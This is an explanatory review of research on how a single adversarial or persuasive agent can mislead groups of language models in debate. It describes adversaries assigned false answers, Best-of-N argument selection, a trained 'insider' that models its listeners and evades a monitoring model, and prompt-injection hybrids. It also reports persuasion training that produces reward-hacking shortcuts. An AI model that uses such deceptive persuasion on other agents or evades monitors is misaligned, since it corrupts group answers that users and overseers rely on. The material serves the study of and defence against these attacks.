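# How one persuasive or adversarial agent can steer a group of language models

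## How groups of language models reach an answer

A large language model is a program that generates text in reply to text. Engineers call it an agent when it has a role and a task and can read messages, then reply or act. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026), a review of 141 studies, uses one of the fuller definitions, which add planning, memory and the use of outside tools. Several agents that share an environment and work by sending each other messages in ordinary language form a multi-agent system.

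Developers combine agents partly to divide labour, for example by having one agent plan and another carry out the plan, and partly to improve accuracy. A model makes mistakes that a different model, or a second run of the same one, may not make, so comparing the answers can catch some of them without retraining or new data.

A group of language models is vulnerable because every agent acts on what the others write, and one of them may have a goal of its own. A persuader is the one agent that tries, honestly or not, to move the others to a chosen answer or action. A persuader whose goal conflicts with the group's task is an adversary. Honest agents pursue the group's task, though they may be mistaken. A listener is an agent that receives a persuader's message and may change its answer.

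### Multi-agent debate, step by step

Most experiments on the subject use some version of a procedure from Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. It runs like this:

1. Each agent receives the question and answers it alone, giving its reasoning.
2. The program that runs the debate pastes the other agents' answers into each agent's next prompt and asks for an updated answer.
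3. Each agent replies, either keeping its answer or changing it. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The program counts the final answers, and the most common one becomes the group's.

Du and colleagues mostly ran three agents for two rounds, and the agents usually converged on their own. Later papers, such as *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025), explicitly describe a final vote. According to Motger and colleagues, multi-agent debate still has no accepted definition. In most published systems, though, every agent reads the other agents' full responses and a vote decides the answer, more by convention than because anyone compared the alternatives.

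In one example from Du and colleagues, two agents had to find the total number of gems in a chest holding 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent set up the algebra wrongly and got 225. The other calculated 140 rubies and 280 emeralds and got the correct total, 595. After reading this solution, the first agent corrected its number of rubies but made a mistake with the emeralds and got 560. A round later it adopted 595, writing that it had reviewed the other solutions and agreed, but it showed no new calculation. It could have accepted a wrong answer in the same words. Du and colleagues remarked that their agents were rather agreeable, and that prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

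With GPT-3.5, a 2023 model, debate raised accuracy on arithmetic from 67% for a single agent to 82%, and on grade-school word problems from 77% to 85%. A plain vote among agents that never read one another's answers reached only 69% and 81%. Debate's advantage over voting has not held up well. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested groups of five agents on seven benchmarks with two small open models. A vote on the agents' first answers averaged 76.9% with one model and 72.4% with the other, compared with 73.8% and 69.9% for the best version of debate.

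Choi and colleagues also offer an explanation, using a model in which each agent holds a degree of belief in every possible answer. An agent draws its reply at random according to those beliefs, then adds one count to an answer each time an agent it can see gives that answer. Under these assumptions, the belief in the correct answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after a round equals its value before. Discussion can change individual agents' beliefs, but on average it doesn't move them towards or away from the correct answer.

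The proof assumes that every agent updates. Suppose instead that one of the N members is a committed agent, which never changes its position, and that its position is wrong. If each honest agent gives the right answer with probability p, each round now produces (N − 1)p correct answers on average instead of Np. By the same arithmetic, the expected belief in the right answer falls every round.

Debate can make a group of language models less accurate even when no agent is adversarial. Wynn and colleagues built ten three-agent groups from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. On a test of common-sense questions, the majority vote became less accurate after debate in all ten groups, although several of the drops were within the margin of error. On two other benchmarks, accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others.

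If the models in a group only vote on their first answers, a persuasive agent has one vote and no chance to influence the others. Exchanging messages gives it that chance, and the benefit of the exchange is disputed.

### Judged debate

The word "debate" has an older meaning in AI safety, which people often confuse with the newer one. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a contest to help people supervise systems that know more than they do. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. The answers may be the same, though the interesting case is where they differ. The agents then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. Each agent tries only to maximise its own chance of winning, and the game is zero-sum, so whatever helps one hurts the other. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in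 AI Debate?* (2019) formalises the game, treating the judge as part of the rules rather than a player and defining "debate error" as the distance between the outcome and the true answer.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the debate game with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport service takes two weeks. The judge could not have listed all these considerations beforehand, but only has to weigh the last one left unrebutted.

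In multi-agent debate, the agents that argue also read each other's arguments and vote on the answer. An agent that reads a bad argument may adopt it, repeat it to the others and vote for it. In judged debate, the debaters have no reason to be convinced, and a lying debater has no vote and faces an opponent whose reward depends on exposing the lie. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) makes the same distinction between debate for oversight and debate for answer generation. Some designs have features of both. Motger and colleagues cite a 2023 system by Liang and others in which agents argue tit for tat while a judge manages the process. Still, a judge's success at identifying the honest debater is weak evidence of whether an agent in a group of peers will keep its correct answer.

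### What one bad member can do

In the usual threat model, the attacker controls only one member of the group. The other agents are honest, the messages arrive unaltered, and the program counts the votes correctly. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, consider this realistic for systems that take in output from third-party models or tools. Their adversary is an ordinary model instructed at the start to commit to a plausible wrong answer without hedging. It has the same length limit and output format as its peers, so it cannot win by writing more.

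A member in this position can give reasons for its answer and object to everyone else's. It can also repeat itself, and the debate procedure helps by delivering its latest message to every listener in every round. In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) reminded their adversary after each round to keep its answer, so that the honest agents would not persuade it to change.

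A persuasive agent might claim authority, or claim that others already agree with it. The standard procedure has no step for checking credentials. A false claim of agreement is easier to catch when every agent reads every answer than in a sparse network, where each agent sees only a few neighbours. Such a claim could work because of conformity, the tendency to change one's answer because others hold a different one. Wynn and colleagues cite earlier work by Estornell and Liu in which agents in the minority went along with a majority whether or not it was right. But those majorities were real, and one agent's report of a majority may have much less influence.

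Finally, the bad member votes. It can do this damage even if every listener ignores its arguments.

In a prompt injection, a message contains hidden instructions that the listener's model treats as a command from its operator. The listener then changes its answer to follow the command, not because a claim persuaded it. Keeping commands separate from data may stop the injection, but it does nothing against a plausible false argument. Attackers can also combine injection and persuasion. Nilayam and colleagues cite a 2025 example by Yu Cui and Hongyang Du, who describe their attack as "conformity-driven prompt injection".

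### Capture, deadlock and the lost vote

An adversary usually wants capture, in which the group adopts the adversary's preferred answer or action. A saboteur may be equally satisfied with deadlock, in which the group reaches no agreement. Du and colleagues note that even cooperative agents are not guaranteed to converge, although theirs nearly always did. A third possibility is that no agent changes its answer and the group just has one fewer good vote.

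Amayuelas and colleagues calculate what the missing vote costs. Take three agents that are each right 80% of the time, independently of one another. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

> 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

Now replace one of them with a member that always votes wrong. Both remaining agents have to be right:

> 0.8² = 0.64

The group's accuracy drops by 25.6 percentage points even though no agent has persuaded another. With five agents, the same calculation shows accuracy falling from 0.942 to 0.819, about half the loss. The calculation assumes that agents make errors independently, but copies of one model tend to fail on the same questions. The more their errors coincide, the less a lost vote lowers accuracy, because the extra votes were adding little.

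In the three-agent case, exactly one of the two honest agents is wrong 32% of the time. If that agent gives the adversary's answer, the answer wins two votes to one, and the adversary captures the group without persuading anyone. If it gives a different wrong answer, the vote splits three ways and the group is deadlocked. Capture alone therefore doesn't prove that the adversary was persuasive, so researchers need to measure what the honest agents did.

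### Four measures

Amayuelas and colleagues use two measures together. The simpler is the change in group accuracy:

> change in group accuracy = share of questions the vote gets right in the last round − the same share in the first round

The adversary votes in both rounds, so subtracting one round's score from the other's largely removes the effect of the lost vote and leaves the effect of the discussion. With GPT-3.5 agents on a test of common misconceptions, the score fell from 47.2% to 21.6% between the two rounds. Comparing the attacked group with one that never contained an adversary measures the combined effect of the lost vote and the persuasion.

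The change in accuracy is also a net figure, so a group that loses five correct answers and fixes five wrong ones shows no change. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) therefore sorts questions by whether a correct majority survived or collapsed, and whether a wrong majority recovered or stayed wrong.

Agreement with the adversary tracks the honest agents' answers directly. For N questions and M agents, one of them the adversary, it is, in any given round:

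> agreement with the adversary = honest answers that match the adversary's ÷ N(M − 1)

The measure is again the last-round value minus the first-round value. Agreement can rise because the listeners adopt the adversary's answer or because the adversary gives in and adopts theirs, which is why the reminder to hold firm matters. Successful persuasion shows up as falling accuracy and rising agreement. If accuracy falls while agreement stays flat, the honest agents have probably switched to wrong answers on their own.

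Nilayam and colleagues count changes of answer instead. A harmful revision is a change that ends in a wrong answer, and it includes a move from one wrong answer to another:

> harmful-revision rate = changes of answer that end wrong ÷ all changes of answer

They take this at the first revision, when the only new thing in front of an honest agent is its peers' opening answers. Their other measure covers the debate from beginning to end. Let C₀ be the number of questions that all honest agents first answered correctly, and C₁ the number of those on which they are all still correct in the final round:

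> flip rate = (C₀ − C₁) ÷ C₀

Suppose a group with two honest agents works through 10 questions. Both honest agents start out correct on 8 of them and are both still correct at the end on 6 of those, so the flip rate is 2/8, or 25%. If the honest agents change their answers 5 times at the first revision, and 4 of those changes end in a wrong answer, the harmful-revision rate is 4/5, or 80%.

The 80% is much higher than the 25% because it is a share of only the 5 changes that occurred, out of a possible 20. If the honest agents had corrected three more mistakes, the rate would have dropped to 4/8, or 50%, with the same number of harmful changes. The rate also barely rises when an adversary joins a group of weak models, because almost all of their revisions are harmful even without one. Nilayam and colleagues introduced the flip rate for that reason. However, the flip rate leaves out every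 question on which the honest agents initially disagreed, and those might be the questions on which they are easiest to persuade.

Both rates need to be compared with those in groups without an adversary. Qian notes that models sometimes change an answer merely because someone asks again. Honest groups also abandon correct answers during discussion.

Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. Some hold that a single persuader can mislead a group, and Amayuelas and colleagues report that accuracy fell by between 10% and almost 40% when one agent argued for a wrong answer. Others hold that a single agent seldom changes a group's answer. Qian's study offers indirect support for this view, since committee members kept their original option in over 90% of comparisons, though the questions were about opinions and no adversary was present. A third view, that honest argument has the advantage,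 goes back to the claim by Irving and colleagues that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

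## The case that one persuader can mislead a group

The simplest way to test whether one persuader can mislead a group is to give one member a wrong answer to argue for. Amayuelas and colleagues did this in 2024. The models they tested are now several generations old, but later studies have kept much of the design.

### An adversary with an assigned answer

Amayuelas and colleagues had groups of three copies of one model debate for three rounds. Two copies were honest. The researchers gave the third a wrong answer along with the question, and told it to make a good case for that answer and rebut the others. They tested five models: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and the smaller open models Llama 3 8B, Qwen 1.5 14B and Yi 1.5 9B. The questions came from four multiple-choice tests covering general exam subjects (MMLU), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medical entrance exams (MedMCQA) and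 Supreme Court cases (Scalr). The researchers drew 100 questions from each test and ran the evaluation five times.

One question was why programs written in C and C++ are prone to buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The right answer is that some of the languages' predefined functions don't check the length of text. The adversary had to defend a different option, that there is no storage check in the external memory. Both honest agents, running on GPT-3.5, started with the right answer. After reading the adversary's case, one decided that the wrong option was "more encompassing" and switched. The other kept its answer, but the adversary's option now had two of the three votes.

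The table shows each group's change from the first round to the last, in percentage points. The first number in each cell is the change in accuracy, and the second is the change in agreement with the adversary.

| Model | Misconceptions | General exam | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +2.6 / −10.4 | −6.0 / −10.0 | −5.6 / −4.7 | +8.8 / −5.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | −25.6 / +40.1 | −29.6 / +27.5 | −20.0 / +39.8 | −22.2 / +35.0 |
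| Llama 3 8B | −12.2 / +32.9 | −25.4 / +39.1 | −23.2 / +42.9 | −14.4 / +41.9 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | −9.2 / +17.7 | −23.2 / +20.0 | −11.8 / +26.5 | −9.4 / +29.9 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −16.6 / +19.4 | −8.6 / +9.8 | −9.0 / +23.4 | −10.6 / +23.3 |

For four of the five models, accuracy fell and agreement with the adversary rose on every test, which indicates successful persuasion. With GPT-4o, agreement instead fell on all four tests, so honest agents that happened to start with the adversary's answer tended to abandon it. GPT-4o's accuracy also fell by about six points on two tests, which suggests that some honest agents switched to wrong answers of their own. Since GPT-4o played both the adversary and the honest agents, the result doesn't show whether it is hard to persuade or just bad at arguing for something false.

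When Amayuelas and colleagues extended the debate on the misconceptions test to as many as nine rounds, honest agents that had switched to the wrong answer did not switch back. They also tested groups of two to six agents. Larger groups were more accurate overall, as one would expect when the adversary's share of the vote shrinks from a half to a sixth, but accuracy still fell from round to round by a similar proportion. Warning the honest agents that one member might be an adversary helped with most models but not all.

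### Choosing the best of several arguments

In a technique called Best-of-N, an adversary writes several arguments for the same wrong answer, and a second model, the preference model, compares each of them with a dummy argument. The adversary sends the one that the preference model ranks highest. This requires extra computation but no training.

Amayuelas and colleagues tried selected arguments on the misconceptions test, with mixed results. Accuracy in the GPT-3.5 groups fell by 32.4 points with selected arguments and 25.6 without them, yet agreement with the adversary rose by only 30.0 points, compared with 40.1 without them. With GPT-4o, a gain of 2.6 points in accuracy became a loss of 5.0, and agreement barely changed. The selected arguments therefore reduced accuracy more without clearly persuading more agents. They may have pushed some honest agents towards a third answer, splitting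 the vote. With only 100 questions, the difference could also be noise.

The researchers also gave the adversary background text on each question from relevant web pages. This made GPT-3.5 slightly less effective. With GPT-4o, agreement rose by 2.5 points instead of falling by 10.4, but the group's accuracy hardly changed.

In *When collaboration fails*, Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) tested much the same techniques and are more confident that they work. They report that one adversarial agent lowered accuracy by 10–40% and raised consensus on wrong answers by more than 30%. They also report that Best-of-N and retrieval, in which an agent looks up documents before it writes, make flawed arguments seem more credible, even when the retrieved material is poor. Adding agents, adding rounds and giving simple warnings did not reliably protect the group.

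A later study reran the Best-of-N methods from both papers against the same newer listeners, copies of Qwen3.5-9B. Without an attack, the honest agents' accuracy was 68.9%. It fell 11 points to 57.8% with the method of Amayuelas and colleagues, and 12.5 points to 56.4% with that of Kraidia and colleagues. These losses are near the bottom of the range that both papers report. The adversary in the rerun was a small model, Qwen3-4B, and a larger one might have lowered accuracy further.

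Best-of-N also has an inherent weakness, because it selects the argument that the preference model scores highest, which may not be the one the listeners find most persuasive.

### Training a persuader

Instructing an ordinary model to argue for a falsehood is a weak test of what a persuader could do, because the model has not been trained to persuade. In *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs* (2026), Bozdag, Acikgoz and colleagues trained a persuader with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and a reward makes the successful kinds more likely. *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that this persuader practised on questions about common misconceptions for about 52,000 episodes and learned to change a single listener's mind. It reasons privately before each message, and its messages can be any length.

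A model trained to persuade may learn to mislead without being told to. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) examined training that rewards a model only for how far it shifts a listener's belief. This training encouraged effective shortcuts that the designers did not want, and could weaken the persuader's ability to detect fabricated claims. Telling the model which techniques were acceptable, or first training it on good examples, helped at first, but the benefit faded as reinforcement learning continued. A developer who rewards an agent only for winning agreement could therefore accidentally create something like an adversary.

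Ju and colleagues went further than Bozdag and colleagues by training a persuader to sway a whole group. They call it an insider because it takes part as a legitimate member and can influence the others only through its messages and stated answers. It has access to the honest agents' instructions and to transcripts of earlier debates, but not to the internals of their models.

The insider first uses the transcripts to train a smaller model that imitates the listeners. This model, which Ju and colleagues call a world model, takes in everything a listener has read so far, then writes the listener's next message and chooses its next answer. From the second round on, its choice matched the real listener's recorded answer 82.7% of the time. That is nearly as well as a second run of the real listener did, which matched the first 84.7% of the time because a listener's answers vary between runs.

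The insider trains against copies of the stand-in and earns a reward when the simulated group adopts the wrong answer. In a real debate, the insider writes eight candidate messages, and the stand-in estimates how likely each listener is to choose the wrong answer after reading each one. The insider sends the message with the highest average estimate. This resembles Best-of-N, but the choice is based on predictions about these particular listeners instead of a general judgement of which argument looks best.

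Ju and colleagues tested the insider in groups with three honest agents, running 1,200 debates per condition on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general exam with up to ten options per question. The insider cut the honest agents' accuracy from 68.9% to 25.4%. The strongest earlier persuader, from Bozdag and colleagues, cut it to 42.8%, and the others cut it to between 53.5% and 60.1%. A majority of the honest agents adopted the insider's chosen answer in more than two-thirds of debates. The insider was also harder for a monitoring model to identify than the earlier persuaders. Filtering suspect messages recovered only part of the lost accuracy, while training the listeners on examples of the attack recovered nearly all of it.

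Ju and colleagues picked each target at random from the incorrect options, so the wrong answers were not especially tempting. In one debate, the question was the sum of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in Python. All three honest agents began with 10. The insider wrote that the numbers add up to 12, called this the correct calculation and claimed that the group had reached a consensus on it. One honest agent then wrote that it agreed with the insider's calculation, and changed its answer to 12.

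Another debate was about a differential equation, and the first step was to solve 2r² + 3r − 2 = 0. The insider gave the solutions as 1 and −2. Putting r = 1 into the equation gives 3 instead of 0, so a one-line check finds the error, but all three honest agents finished with the insider's answer.

### Which part of the attack matters

Ju and colleagues removed the training and the selection of messages separately:

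| Insider | Accuracy of the honest agents |
|---|---|
| No insider | 68.9% |
| Untrained, sends its first message | 61.0% |
| Untrained, selects from eight messages | 55.2% |
| Trained, sends its first message | 31.9% |
| Trained, selects from eight messages | 25.4% |

The insider gives the same wrong answer in all four attacked conditions, so the 35.6-point difference between 61.0% and 25.4% must come from what it writes. This is some of the clearest evidence that arguments can sway a group. Most of that difference comes from training. The untrained insider, a small model with instructions to mislead, lowered the honest agents' score by only 7.9 points.

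Training had three stages. In the first stage, the insider learned to prefer messages that the stand-in rated highly, after which accuracy was 57.1%. Reinforcement learning then lowered accuracy to 45.4%. A second round of preference training, on messages the insider had written in debates with the real listeners, lowered it to 31.9%.

Selecting messages with the stand-in also helped other persuaders. When Ju and colleagues limited Bozdag and colleagues' persuader to short messages without private reasoning, the honest agents scored 46.4%. Adding the selection step lowered their score to 37.7%.

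The comparison on MMLU-Pro favours the new insider, which trained on questions from that test, whereas the earlier persuader trained on TruthfulQA. Ju and colleagues therefore compared the two on 50 TruthfulQA questions that neither had seen. With one short message per turn, the earlier persuader cut accuracy from 65.6% to 28.7% and the insider cut it to 25.6%, but the gap between them is too small to mean much with so few questions. On medical questions, which were new to both, the earlier persuader at full length cut accuracy from 84.0% to 45.3%, and the full insider cut it to 33.7%. The size of the insider's lead thus depends on the test, but both lowered accuracy substantially. The insider also worked on three other unfamiliar tests, and it lowered accuracy by 38 to 53 points across all four.

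### Preventing agreement

Ju and colleagues also tested an insider with a different goal, which was to prevent agreement. In a numerical consensus game, three honest agents start at random whole-number positions between 0 and 20 and try to gather at the same one within ten rounds. No position is more correct than another. In each round, every agent sees the others' positions and previous messages, then writes a short message and moves. The insider wins if the honest agents never meet.

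The honest agents agreed in 45.8% of games without an attack and in 14.0% with the trained insider. Much cruder adversaries also reduced agreement. It fell to 30.4% with one that announced a random position each round and a message supporting it, and to 24.4% with one that always announced the end of the line farthest from the group's average. The second had about two-thirds of the trained insider's effect, so the game is weaker evidence of skilled persuasion than the debates are. Wording still made some difference, because an adversary that had learned which positions to announce, but not what to write, reduced agreement only to 23.2%, compared with the trained insider's 14.0%.

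Even after 50 rounds, agents in larger groups, with four to eight honest agents, had not reached agreement in nearly two-thirds of attacked games. Without an attack, between a third and a half of games ended without agreement.

### How much of the damage is persuasion?

Amayuelas and colleagues count the adversary's vote, so in a group of three the adversary can win by persuading one other agent. The loss they highlight, 10% to almost 40%, appears to include the effect of that vote. Between the first and last rounds, the largest fall was 29.6 points in the basic attack and 32.4 points with Best-of-N, so the top of the range probably comes from comparing attacked groups with groups that had no adversary. Ju and colleagues count only the honest agents' answers, so their insider must persuade at least two of the three to win a majority.

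The round-by-round figures largely avoid that problem, but some of the accuracy lost during debate might have been lost without an adversary, as it was in the honest groups that Wynn and colleagues tested. Subtracting the change in an honest group over the same rounds would show how much of the loss the adversary caused. Honest confusion is a less plausible explanation for the 40-point rise in agreement, because the agents would have had to drift towards the same wrong answer that the researchers had assigned to the adversary.

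An honest group can also contain a member that behaves much like an adversary. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* (2026), three models debated what was wrong with plants in photographs. Grok-4.20-Fast changed its verdict in only 1.3% of cases and was among the least accurate of the three. Yet Qwen-VL cited Grok's reasoning 324 times when it changed its own verdict. These citations are Qwen-VL's own explanations, which may not be the real causes. Still, a good experiment should compare an adversary with both a cooperative agent and an honest one that is stubborn and wrong. The untrained insider in the study by Ju and colleagues nearly provides such a comparison, because it holds the same wrong answer but hasn't learned how to argue for it.

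In that study, two of the three honest agents in each debate had neutral instructions, but the third was described in its prompt as extremely suggestible and instructed to prefer answers that others argued for. This makes the attack easier, but it can't account for the whole result. The majority of the honest agents was wrong in about 74% of attacked debates, compared with 31% of debates without an attack, and a wrong majority must include at least one neutral agent.

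A rough calculation suggests much the same. If the suggestible agent had always finished wrong, the two neutral agents would have averaged 38.1%, still far below the 68.9% that honest agents average without an attack. The same calculation for the persuader from Bozdag and colleagues gives 64.2%, so on MMLU-Pro it may have swayed the neutral agents only slightly. On the medical questions, the neutral agents would have averaged about 68%, compared with 84% for an unattacked group, which suggests that it swayed some of them too. A suggestible agent can also do indirect harm, because once it switches, the neutral agents read two messages in favour of the wrong answer.

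Ju and colleagues also limited how much the listeners could reason in writing. In the debates, the honest agents had to argue in one to three sentences, and in the consensus game the instructions prohibited written reasoning. *Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) found that models which reason at length before answering hold their initial beliefs more firmly. Such listeners might have caught the mistake in the differential equation. But the same study found that reasoning models become much more persuasive when they share their reasoning, so longer reasoning could also help an adversary.

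MAD-Spear, Cui and Du's 2025 attack on debates between language models, relies partly on prompt injection, so its success doesn't show how well an argument could mislead the group without hidden commands.

It is also unclear how far the results extend to other listeners. Ju and colleagues used Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, for the honest agents in all their debates. In the consensus game, they tested the insider against six other models without retraining it, and it was the strongest adversary against four. Against Gemma-3-12B, it lowered agreement from 94.1% to 75.3%, but an adversary that announced random positions lowered it nearly as much, to 78.5%. Results with newer models also depend heavily on which model is arguing. In one setting in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 clearly influenced GPT-5.4 Mini, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no detectable effect.

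## The case that a lone voice rarely moves a group, and the comparison with people

Asch (1951), in *Effects of group pressure upon the modification and distortion of judgments*, studied lone dissenters in human groups. He seated a participant among seven to nine confederates secretly working for him and presented the session as a vision test. Everyone looked at a line and said aloud which of three others matched it in length. On the critical trials, the confederates spoke first and all named the same obviously wrong line.

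Participants repeated the wrong answer on about 32% of critical trials, though about a quarter of the participants never did. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, compare this with a version in which one confederate gave the right answer. In that version, participants repeated the wrong answer only about 5.5% of the time.

Asch measured how well one person withstands a majority, which is nearly the reverse of how well one person persuades a majority. Still, his results suggest that a lone dissenter may give up before persuading anybody, and that one dissenter can make it easier for others who already disagree to say so, even without offering an argument.

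In 1969, Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux tested a minority's influence by showing blue slides to groups of six people, two of whom were confederates who called every slide green. The other four called a slide green in about 8% of their answers, and about a third of them did so at least once. When the confederates said "green" for only two-thirds of the slides, that share fell to about 1%. A consistent minority therefore has some influence on people, but far less than a unanimous majority has, and this minority had two members rather than one.

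### Twelve jurors

In Sidney Lumet's film *12 Angry Men* (1957), a jury first votes eleven to one to convict a young man of murdering his father. The dissenter, Juror 8, gradually persuades the others to acquit. In *12 Angry AI Agents*, Ersoz (2026) staged the same deliberation with language models to see whether the dissenter would still persuade the others.

Each of the twelve agents received a persona from the film, including an occupation, biases, a way of speaking and arguments to raise. All could read a case file with eight items of evidence, such as the knife and a neighbour's testimony. Another model chose who spoke next, under a rule that gave Juror 8 chances to speak even when nobody agreed with him. The jurors voted after every twelve turns. A run ended when the vote was unanimous, when three votes in a row brought no change, or after 150 turns.

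Ersoz tested GPT-4o and Llama-4-Scout, an open model from Meta, in three conditions. In the baseline, the prompts assigned the jurors the film's opening votes, eleven to one. In the second condition, the prompts kept those votes but also told the jurors to weigh all the evidence fairly and to change their minds if a counter-argument was sound. In the third, the prompts assigned no votes, and the jurors formed their own first opinions. Each model ran three times in each condition, for a total of 18 runs.

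Seventeen of the 18 ended in a hung jury. The exception was an acquittal by Llama-4-Scout in the condition without assigned votes. The table shows the average number of times a juror changed its vote during a run, in either direction.

| Condition | GPT-4o | Llama-4-Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned votes (baseline) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Assigned votes, told to be open-minded | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| No assigned votes | 0.7 | 3.3 |

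In the run that ended in acquittal, the jurors changed their votes only six times in total, so at least six of the twelve must have favoured acquittal at the first vote. None of the 18 runs therefore matched the film, in which one juror persuades the other eleven.

No jury convicted, so the majority also failed in the runs that ended in a hung jury. Juror 8 could not steer these groups, but the dissent was enough to block a verdict because the verdict had to be unanimous. If the jurors had decided by majority vote, as groups in multi-agent debate usually do, all six GPT-4o juries with assigned votes would have convicted, because too few jurors changed sides to prevent it.

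The experiment is also small, as Ersoz acknowledges. He used a single case with three runs per condition, and he reports no significance tests. The more serious problem is that the personas were written to be stubborn. Juror 3 is "absolutely certain" of the defendant's guilt, Juror 10 votes out of bigotry, and Juror 7 wants to get to a baseball game. An agent that plays one of these characters faithfully will ignore good arguments, even without an assigned vote.

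Juror 8 is also a poor stand-in for an adversary. His persona is patient, never aggressive, and prefers questions to declarations. He wants the jury to discuss the evidence properly, which is the group's task, and nobody trained him to win. The result is therefore better evidence of how hard it is for an honest dissenter to persuade a group than of how much damage a dishonest one could do.

Some agents seem to have treated the discussion as a film script. The Llama jurors, often led by the foreman, announced that the jury was unanimous when it wasn't, and a few wrote "THE END" or described themselves leaving the room. These announcements didn't end the deliberation, because the program collected each juror's vote separately. A system that relied on the foreman's announcement would have wrongly recorded a unanimous verdict.

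Ersoz attributes GPT-4o's rigidity to heavier use of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of training that rewards a model for responses people prefer. On this account, training a model to be a consistent assistant also teaches it not to abandon a position. Comparing two models can't establish that, because GPT-4o and Llama-4-Scout come from different developers and differ in their data and design as well as in this training. OpenAI also hasn't disclosed its exact procedure, so the premise that GPT-4o had more of this training is partly a guess.

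### Dissenters who give in

Juror 8's persona is "unshakeable", but agents without such a persona often abandon a minority opinion. Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) reported early evidence of this with GPT-3.5-Turbo in *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration*. They formed groups of five agents, assigned each agent a nationality, and asked survey questions about international relations, such as whether Ukraine should join the European Union. Each agent answered privately before and after taking part in a group discussion.

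In groups that began split four to one, the lone dissenter changed its private opinion in 46% of cases after a debate and in 51% after a discussion framed as collaboration. About 88% of the dissenters that changed adopted the group's answer. In groups split three to two, members of the minority changed their opinions nearly as often, 42–44% of the time.

Some of the dissenters' changes of opinion reflect general instability. Members of the four-agent majorities also changed their opinions in roughly 30% of cases, as did about 14% of agents in groups that had agreed from the start. Pressure from the majority probably explains only the amount by which the dissenters' rate of 46–51% exceeds these rates.

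However, the rates that Baltaji and colleagues report imply that the group's final answer matched the lone dissenter's original opinion in at least a quarter of the four-to-one discussions. That is more than one would expect if dissenters never had any effect, but it is hard to interpret because groups that began unanimous ended with a different answer at least 15–20% of the time, and the model that summarised each discussion sometimes made mistakes. The agent that spoke first also had an outsize influence on the outcome, but first speakers with a minority opinion often didn't use that advantage. Some changed their stated view before anyone else had spoken, after learning only the other participants' nationalities.

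These were matters of opinion, where giving way isn't necessarily a mistake. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, used reasoning questions with definite answers. Their benchmark, BenchForm, has 3,299 multiple-choice questions. A model answers each question once alone and once after reading the answers of six scripted peers. They counted how often a model got a question right alone but wrong after reading the peers' answers. When all six peers gave wrong answers, this rate averaged 23.5% across five large models, ranging from 10.0% for Llama 3.1 405B to 39.7% for Gemma 2 27B. The average rose to 31.3% when the peers had answered correctly in earlier rounds.

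Peers' past errors could do even more harm. When peers who had been wrong in earlier rounds gave the correct answer, models rejected it 47.2% of the time, even though it was also their own answer. An agent's reputation can therefore matter as much as the number of agents that agree with it.

### One ally is not always enough

Asch found that having a single ally nearly removed the pressure to conform. If this held for language models, one honest agent could protect the others from a false consensus just by disagreeing with it.

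Weng and colleagues tested how two models responded when some of their six peers dissented. Llama3-70B behaved roughly as people do. It made far fewer conformity errors as the majority shrank, and the largest change came when the first peer dissented. In one of the settings with earlier rounds, its error rate fell from 69.9% with six peers in agreement to 32.6% with three. In at least one setting, Qwen2-72B's error rate instead rose from 30.0% to 39.9% when a single peer dissented. Weng and colleagues suggest that the lone dissenter increased the pressure to conform, but they don't establish why.

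Soffer and colleagues ran a larger test with twelve open models. For each model, they kept only the questions it could answer alone, then showed it the answers of seven peers, each a single letter with no reasons. When all seven gave the same wrong answer, the models adopted it 13.3% of the time, compared with 32% for Asch's participants. Asking the models to reason before answering lowered the rate to 6.7%. The comparison with people is loose, because Asch's participants compared the lengths of lines and most of the models' questions were about other things, but it gives no sign that models are unusually likely to conform.

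The ally, however, helped the models much less than it helped people. Soffer and colleagues labelled each peer as belonging to the model's own group or to another one. The groups were AI systems and humans, different families of models, or simply "Blue" and "Green". The models agreed with a wrong majority from their own group in 16.7% of cases. Adding one correct ally from that group barely changed the rate, to 16.4%, while a correct ally from the other group raised it to 21.4%. An ally helped only when it belonged to the model's own group and the majority belonged to the other, in which case the rate fell from 7.6% to 5.2%.

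With reasoning, the harmful effect of an outside ally mostly disappeared. Earlier experiments without group labels had mixed results on allies. In one that Soffer and colleagues cite, a few correct answers reduced conformity on visual tasks, but in another, one correct ally increased conformity in most of the models tested. An honest agent that only states the right answer therefore can't rely on the effect that Asch observed. These results don't show what the same agent could achieve with a good argument, because the peers in Soffer and colleagues' experiment gave no arguments.

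### Speaking up for a silent majority

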